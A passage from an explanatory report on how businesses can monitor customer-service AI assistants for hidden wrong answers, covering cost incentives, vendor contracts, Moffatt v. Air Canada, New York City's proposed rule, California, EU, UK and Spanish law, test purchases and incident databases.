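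### Changing who pays for hidden failures

The person responsible for monitoring shouldn't report to whoever promised the savings. At the retailer, this could be someone in finance or internal audit who answers to the chief executive and whose pay doesn't depend on the containment rate. This person draws the random samples, sees the reviewers' verdicts before the service manager does, and can order a look-back. Reviewers can stay in the customer service team, because they need to know the returns policy. In a small company, the owner may have to oversee the monitoring.

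Monitoring also needs a budget that the service manager can't cut in a bad quarter. In the earlier example, reviewers, the grader and corrections cost $4,800 a month. If employees would otherwise have handled the 21,500 conversations that the assistant really solves, at $4 each, the assistant saves about $60,000 a month after Fin's fees. The retailer could set aside 8% of that saving for monitoring for as long as the assistant runs, and the remaining 92% should still justify running it if the original case was strong.

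A change in accounting could remove much of the reason not to look for customers who were wrongly refused money. Each month, the monitoring owner uses the samples to estimate how much the assistant has wrongly refused, and the finance team deducts that amount from the customer service budget whether or not anyone has claimed it. Once the $6,000 a month has been deducted, finding the customers costs the service manager nothing more, and monitoring shows the gain of $2,920 instead of a loss. The money goes to those customers as staff identify them. Whatever remains after two years could go to a charity, so the retailer never profits from failing to find someone. A single month's estimate would be rough because it depends on a handful of errors, so finance should use an average over several months.

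Contracts can make vendors share the cost. The vendor could agree to tell every client when it finds a fault at one of them, and to pay for refunds and look-backs that follow from its own changes. The two sides could also agree that, if they dispute the cause, whichever of them was supposed to keep the relevant trace but can't produce it is presumed responsible. This would give the vendor a reason to keep good records. The retailer should also check that it is allowed to publish its results, because some software licences forbid clients to publish tests of the product.

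Publishing would give customers some of the information needed for competition to work. Each quarter, the retailer could report its error rate with the margin of uncertainty, the usual wait to reach a person, and the number of customers it found and repaid without waiting for a complaint. But a shop that admits to a 2% error rate may look worse than a competitor that has never measured its own. Shops could avoid this by agreeing on common definitions through a trade association and publishing on the same day. Until they do, the number of customers repaid is the easiest figure for one shop to publish alone, because it gives people a reason to buy there.

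## What the law requires and what outsiders can check

A deployer that would rather not know about its hidden failures can decline every measure described so far, from independent oversight to repaying customers who never filed a claim. The law could make wrong answers more expensive for deployers or require deployers to search for them. Most current rules make a wrong answer more expensive once somebody has noticed it, and few require a search.

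### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the airline's rule against applications after the trip. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36, applied within a week and emailed the airline through the winter. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and noted the problem so that Air Canada could update the chatbot, but the airline still didn't pay.

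British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, heard the case as *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Rivers (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which requires the customer to show that the company owed them a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because a chatbot is just part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site, since a customer has no reason to know that one page is accurate and another isn't. On that reasoning, a notice telling customers to double-check the answers, like the one on New York's business chatbot,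 may not protect a deployer either.

Moffatt won C$650.88, the difference between the price paid and the cost of two bereavement fares, including taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision in Moffatt v. Air Canada is famous but has little legal weight. It came from a tribunal rather than a court (Business Law Today). In a post to a mailing list for lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada a misrepresentation by an AI chatbot*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also defended itself badly. It relied on its contract terms without supplying a copy, and gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot.

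A better-prepared company could use its monitoring records to argue that it had taken reasonable care. An airline that had tested its chatbot on bereavement fares every week, and corrected the errors it found, would have a much stronger defence. But if its reviewers had reported the error months earlier and nobody had fixed it, its defence would be weaker than if it had never checked.

Two European rulings also support holding companies responsible for wrong information they provide, though neither involved a chatbot. Two weeks after the Moffatt decision, the regional court in Kiel, Germany, held a business information service liable for wrongly reporting that a company faced deletion from the commercial register. The court rejected the service's defense that software had processed the entry without human involvement. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2015 case about the cable company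 UPC, holding that wrong information given to a single subscriber could be a misleading commercial practice, even if the mistake was unintentional and he could have found the right answer himself. Under that ruling, a consumer authority doesn't have to prove carelessness, so monitoring records would help a company less.

Individual claims still put little pressure on a deployer to look for hidden failures. Moffatt noticed the error, had a screenshot and pursued the airline for 15 months. If one in 20 of the 24 customers who complain to the retailer each month did the same and each won $800, the retailer would pay them $960 a month and pay nothing to the 776 customers who don't complain. That $960 is a fifth of the $4,800 it would spend on monitoring.

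### New York City's proposed rule

On 20 October 2026, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection proposed a rule on automated customer service. *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot ‘doom loops’ in New York* (Gold, 2026) describes its target as a "doom loop" of customer service chatbots. *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026) reports that the rule would apply to any company doing business in the city, wherever it is based, and to any system in which technology does all or "substantially all" of the communicating. It would therefore cover both the retailer's assistant and a 20-year-old phone menu.

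New York City's proposed rules would require businesses to tell customers at the start that they aren't dealing with a human representative, and would make failing to do so a deceptive trade practice, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*. A business that promises customer service would also break the rules if it repeatedly and unreasonably sent people to menus that can't help them, or gave them irrelevant or wrong answers, according to *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped* (Brinsa, 2026).

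Under the draft, if an automated system offers no way to reach a person, the city presumes that the business is breaking the rule unless the business proves otherwise. Customers therefore don't have an absolute right to a person. The simplest way to avoid the presumption is to offer a single step, such as "Press 0", that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. If no employee is free or the queue is unreasonably long, the business can choose one of seven alternatives: state when employees are available, give customers a number to call or text, direct them to email, an online form or a live chat, or let them record a message and ask for a call back by a stated time.

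Under most of these options, the customer has to contact the business again, so the business could comply without connecting her to anyone that day. Brinsa gives the gist of a public comment from someone who had spent more than four minutes with a pharmacy's AI phone system and wanted only a voicemail inbox. The callback option would be an improvement for that customer. It would help less for someone disputing a charge if the employee who calls back can't reverse it.

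The fine would be $525 for the first violation, $1,050 for the second and $3,500 for each one after that, plus restitution to the people harmed. If the city counted ten affected customers as ten violations, the fines would total $29,575, but if it counted one faulty returns page as one violation, the fine would be $525. Restitution matters more for hidden failures, since it could reach customers who never complained, though someone would first have to find them.

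Another provision would prevent a business from defending itself by arguing that it had used or relied on a technology. It would apply to every law and rule the department enforces, not just those about customer service. This would make the main holding of the Moffatt decision a city rule. In September, the department and two other city agencies had already said that businesses remain responsible for a deceptive claim even if a chatbot generated it.

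The draft's record-keeping rules come closest to requiring businesses to look for hidden failures. At least once a year, businesses would have to count how many automated interactions ended in a resolution without a transfer to a person, and how many involved a customer who had already used the system in the previous 72 hours. The second count is a useful check on the first. Brinsa also welcomes "resolved" as a stricter standard than containment, but whether it is stricter depends on who defines it. Several vendors count a case as resolved when the customer goes silent, so unless the city sets its own definition, the retailer could report 26,000 resolutions a month when the true number is 21,500.

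The repeat count would miss customers who gave up, phoned instead or came back on the fourth day. Chatbots Behaving Badly, Brinsa's own site, adds that the required logs separate customers who reached a person from those who joined a queue or received an alternative, but don't show whether anyone then corrected the charge. It is also unclear whether "repeatedly" covers a wrong answer given once to each of 150 customers, as with the retailer's old returns page. This fault doesn't resemble a doom loop, because each customer leaves after one clear reply.

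The rule is still a proposal. The department scheduled a public hearing for 19 November, and its commissioner, Samuel Levine, said the start date would depend on the number of comments. Companies would then get a transition period. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) predicts more aggressive enforcement from the department, which has gained money and staff and whose commissioner came from the Federal Trade Commission.

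### California's law and the objections of business

Three weeks before the city's proposal, California's governor signed a law with a similar purpose, though the city's administration calls its proposal the first of its kind in the country. The table combines details from *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) and Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026).

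| | New York City (proposed) | California, Assembly Bill 1609 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | No date yet | 1 January 2027 |
| Companies covered | Any that do business in the city | Those with annual revenue of at least $500 million |
| Disclosure | At the start of the conversation | Clear and conspicuous, with a ban on presenting a chatbot as human |
| Reaching a person | One step into a queue, or a permitted alternative | Within 15 minutes of a request, or by appointment within one business day |
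| Penalties | $525, then $1,050, then $3,500 each, plus restitution | Up to $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |

The law requires only a good-faith effort to meet the 15-minute limit. A Slashdot commenter predicts that companies will schedule a call for the next day and then say the customer didn't pick up. The right to reach a person also helps only customers who know they need one. A customer who believes a wrong answer about her returns period won't ask for a person, and these provisions don't require the company to check the answers she received.

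The US Chamber of Commerce has objected to a separate package of AI bills in New York's City Council, and several of its arguments also apply to the proposed rule. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) warns that broad definitions could cover customer service tools that are far less risky than the most advanced AI systems. Tomkowitz also asks for clear standards before enforcement begins and argues that adding local rules to state ones increases the burden on small businesses.

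The first objection seems weak. The proposed rule addresses refunds people can't get and accounts they can't access, and the harm is the same whether a language model or an old phone menu causes it. To justify the rule, the city cites a 2023 Gartner survey in which chatbots resolved 58% of returns and cancellations but only 17% of billing disputes. Those figures are too old to describe current systems, but they support the city's concern about disputes over money. Levine told reporters that companies "have hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints" and that AI would probably make this worse.

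The request for clear standards is more persuasive. A shop can't easily tell in advance how many wrong answers are "unreasonable", and a transition period doesn't settle the number. The city could publish examples, or treat regular sampling and prompt repayment as evidence of reasonable conduct. The second option would also give businesses a reason to look for errors. Small shops don't have to staff a phone line at night, because the rule also accepts a contact form with a promised reply time, which costs little. The rule is meant to be expensive for shops that cover their costs by removing every way to reach a person.

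### What the EU AI Act requires of an ordinary service chatbot

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It distinguishes between providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name. Deployers use an AI system in their work. The vendor of a ready-made assistant is normally the provider, while a retailer that builds its own assistant is both provider and deployer.

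For an ordinary service chatbot, the main duty is in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The provider must design the system so that people know by their first interaction at the latest that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably observant person. Breaking this rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

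The Act's much heavier duties apply to high-risk systems. The uses listed in its Annex III include assessing a person's creditworthiness, setting prices for life and health insurance, and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. A shop's returns assistant and a bank's chatbot that explains opening hours aren't on the list, but a chatbot that assesses loan applicants would normally be high-risk.

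Article 72 requires only providers of high-risk AI systems to run post-market monitoring, the continuous collection and analysis of data about a system after its release. Deployers of high-risk systems have a narrower duty under Article 26. Many guides wrongly claim that every company using AI must run post-market monitoring.

| Duty | Who has it | Does it cover the retailer's assistant? |
|---|---|---|
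| Make clear that people are dealing with an AI | Provider | Yes |
| Collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life | Provider of a high-risk system | No |
| Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, and stop using it if it presents a serious enough risk | Deployer of a high-risk system | No |
| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Both, for logs under their control | No |
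| Report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days | Provider of a high-risk system; its deployer must alert the provider and the authorities immediately | No |

Even these duties are not yet in force. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Until then, the AI Act requires little more than disclosure from a bank, although other financial and consumer law still applies.

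Once the high-risk duties start, the provider will have to look for failures that nobody has reported, because the Act requires it to gather data "actively and systematically". The deployer's duty depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If those tell a bank to watch for outages and error messages, the bank could follow them exactly and still miss every fluent wrong answer. The Act requires reports only of serious incidents, which means death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A wrongly refused $60 refund wouldn't qualify, but a credit system that discriminated against an ethnic group could.

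EU consumer law fills some of the gap for ordinary chatbots, since a wrong answer about returns can count as a misleading practice under the ruling against UPC. The law penalises such answers but doesn't specify how the shop should find them. Since 19 June 2026, an EU directive has also let customers of financial services sold at a distance ask for a person if the seller uses an online tool such as a chatbot.

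### The United Kingdom and Spain

The UK has no general AI law, but its Competition and Markets Authority published guidance in 2026 on using AI agents under consumer law. A business is responsible for what its agent tells customers, just as it is for what its employees tell them, even if another company supplied the agent. The guidance advises businesses to check regularly that the agent gives correct results and to act quickly when it doesn't. These checks are closer to the work described in earlier sections than anything the AI Act requires of a shop. The guidance creates no separate legal duty, but the authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the underlying law. A company that ignored the guidance would have trouble arguing that it had been careful.

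The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, sets a stricter rule for banks, insurers and other financial firms. They must regularly monitor the outcomes their retail customers get, including whether some groups do worse than others, and their boards must review the results at least once a year. If a firm finds that its acts or omissions have caused customers foreseeable harm, it must put this right, whether it learned of the harm from a complaint or from its own monitoring.

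Of the rules discussed here, this one most clearly requires firms to look for hidden failures in live service. A British bank that waited for complaints about its assistant would not meet it. But the rule doesn't prescribe a method, so a bank could still choose measures that make its performance look better than it is. A regulator could check whether the monitoring was serious by asking for the error rate in a random sample and the number of customers the bank had repaid without receiving a complaint.

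Spain's customer service law of December 2025 covers large companies and suppliers of basic services such as energy, transport and telecoms. They have until late December 2026 to adapt. Customers can ask to speak to a person, and companies may not rely on automated answering alone. The law sets a target of answering 95% of calls within three minutes on average, and a limit of 15 working days for resolving complaints. An outside auditor must check the service's quality measurements every year.

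These rules should make it easier to complain, but they mainly measure how fast a company deals with customers who get in touch. An electricity company could answer every call within a minute, settle each complaint in a week and pass its audit while its assistant gave thousands of people the wrong cancellation fee. The audit could find such errors only if the auditor also read a random sample of conversations.

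### What test purchases and reporters can find

Even where the law doesn't require a deployer to monitor its system, outsiders may check it. Consumer authorities in the EU have had the power since 2020 to make test purchases, under a false identity if necessary. An inspector could order a lamp from the retailer, report it as cracked and see whether the refund arrives. This finds failures that customers would miss, because the inspector knows the law and checks the payment.

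Thirty requests would be enough to learn something. If the assistant's error rate on refunds were 6%, as in the retailer's high-stakes sample, the chance of at least one error in 30 typical requests would be

1 − 0.94³⁰ ≈ 84%

The inspectors would have to buy $1,800 worth of lamps but would get most of the money back. A single wrong answer could be enough under the ruling against UPC, whereas New York would also have to show that the failures were repeated and unreasonable. The test wouldn't reveal how many real customers the fault had affected. To find that out, the inspectors would need the retailer's traces, and the only outsider likely to get them is a regulator that can demand records. If the retailer deletes everything after 90 days, the traces may be gone before even the regulator requests them.

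Reporters have no such power, but they can publish immediately. They tested New York's business chatbot effectively because anyone could open it and the correct legal answers were public. An assistant that requires a login is much harder to test, since reporters need an account, an order and a complaint.

Academic researchers usually test models on simulated service desks, as most of the experiments described earlier did. Their results can warn a deployer about a model's weaknesses, but the tests leave out the deployer's own documents, tools and instructions, where many errors begin. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from very large online platforms, but these have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, far more than an ordinary shop.

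### Testing the product that people use

Outsiders can also end up testing a different product from the one people use. Suppose a consumer organisation asks several general-purpose chatbots what customers can claim when goods are faulty, and one gets a third of its answers wrong.

The chatbot's developer objects that part of the test used its developer interface, which other companies' software uses to send text to the model. The public uses the website, where the developer adds its own instructions and safeguards. The organisation replies that it got comparable results on the website.

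The objection is reasonable in principle, because the same model can answer differently with other instructions or without a search tool. The organisation's reply answers it only if enough questions were repeated on the website. If the organisation asked 100 questions by each route and a third of the answers were wrong both times, the true error rates could still differ by about 13 percentage points. A tester can avoid most of this dispute by asking every question through the public page several times, on the same days, and publishing the full answers with dates.

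For deployers, though, the result from the developer interface may matter more, because a shop that builds its assistant directly on the model would connect through that interface. If safeguards from the developer's website don't operate there, the shop has to supply and test its own. A manager who likes the model's answers on the website can't assume that the shop's assistant will give the same ones.

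Error rates for general chatbots can't be applied to customer service, so the organisation would learn more by testing shops' own assistants. Each quarter, it could ask 20 of them the same 50 questions about faulty goods and compare the answers with the law and each shop's published returns policy. As with test customers, the questions would have to change every quarter. The organisation would still learn little about individual accounts, since it can't see whether a real customer's refund went out.

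### Incident databases

Several public databases collect cases in which AI systems caused harm. The best known are the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, which has been public since 2020 and includes the Air Canada case. The OECD monitor uses software to find incidents in the news. A deployer can use either one to see in a few minutes how similar systems have gone wrong.

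Incident databases can't show how often service assistants fail, or whether one vendor's product is safer than another's. A database may hold five cases about one product and none about its competitor because the first has more customers, or because a reporter happened to use it. Nobody counts the conversations that went well, so there is no total from which to calculate a failure rate. Errors that bring no complaint rarely become news stories, so they hardly appear in the databases.

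Deployers' own records would be a much better source, but companies have little reason to publish faults that nobody else has noticed. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s by letting pilots and controllers in the United States report mistakes in confidence to a system run by NASA. In many cases, reporting an unintentional mistake protects them from a penalty. A trade association or regulator could run a similar system for customer service, collecting the cause of each fault, the number of people affected and how the deployer found it. A deployer should have to repay the affected customers before it is protected from a penalty.

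Until something like that exists, the retailer can take test questions from the public databases. For example, after reading about the Air Canada case, someone could ask the retailer's assistant in 29 different ways whether a customer can still claim a discount after a purchase, and compare the replies with the written policy.
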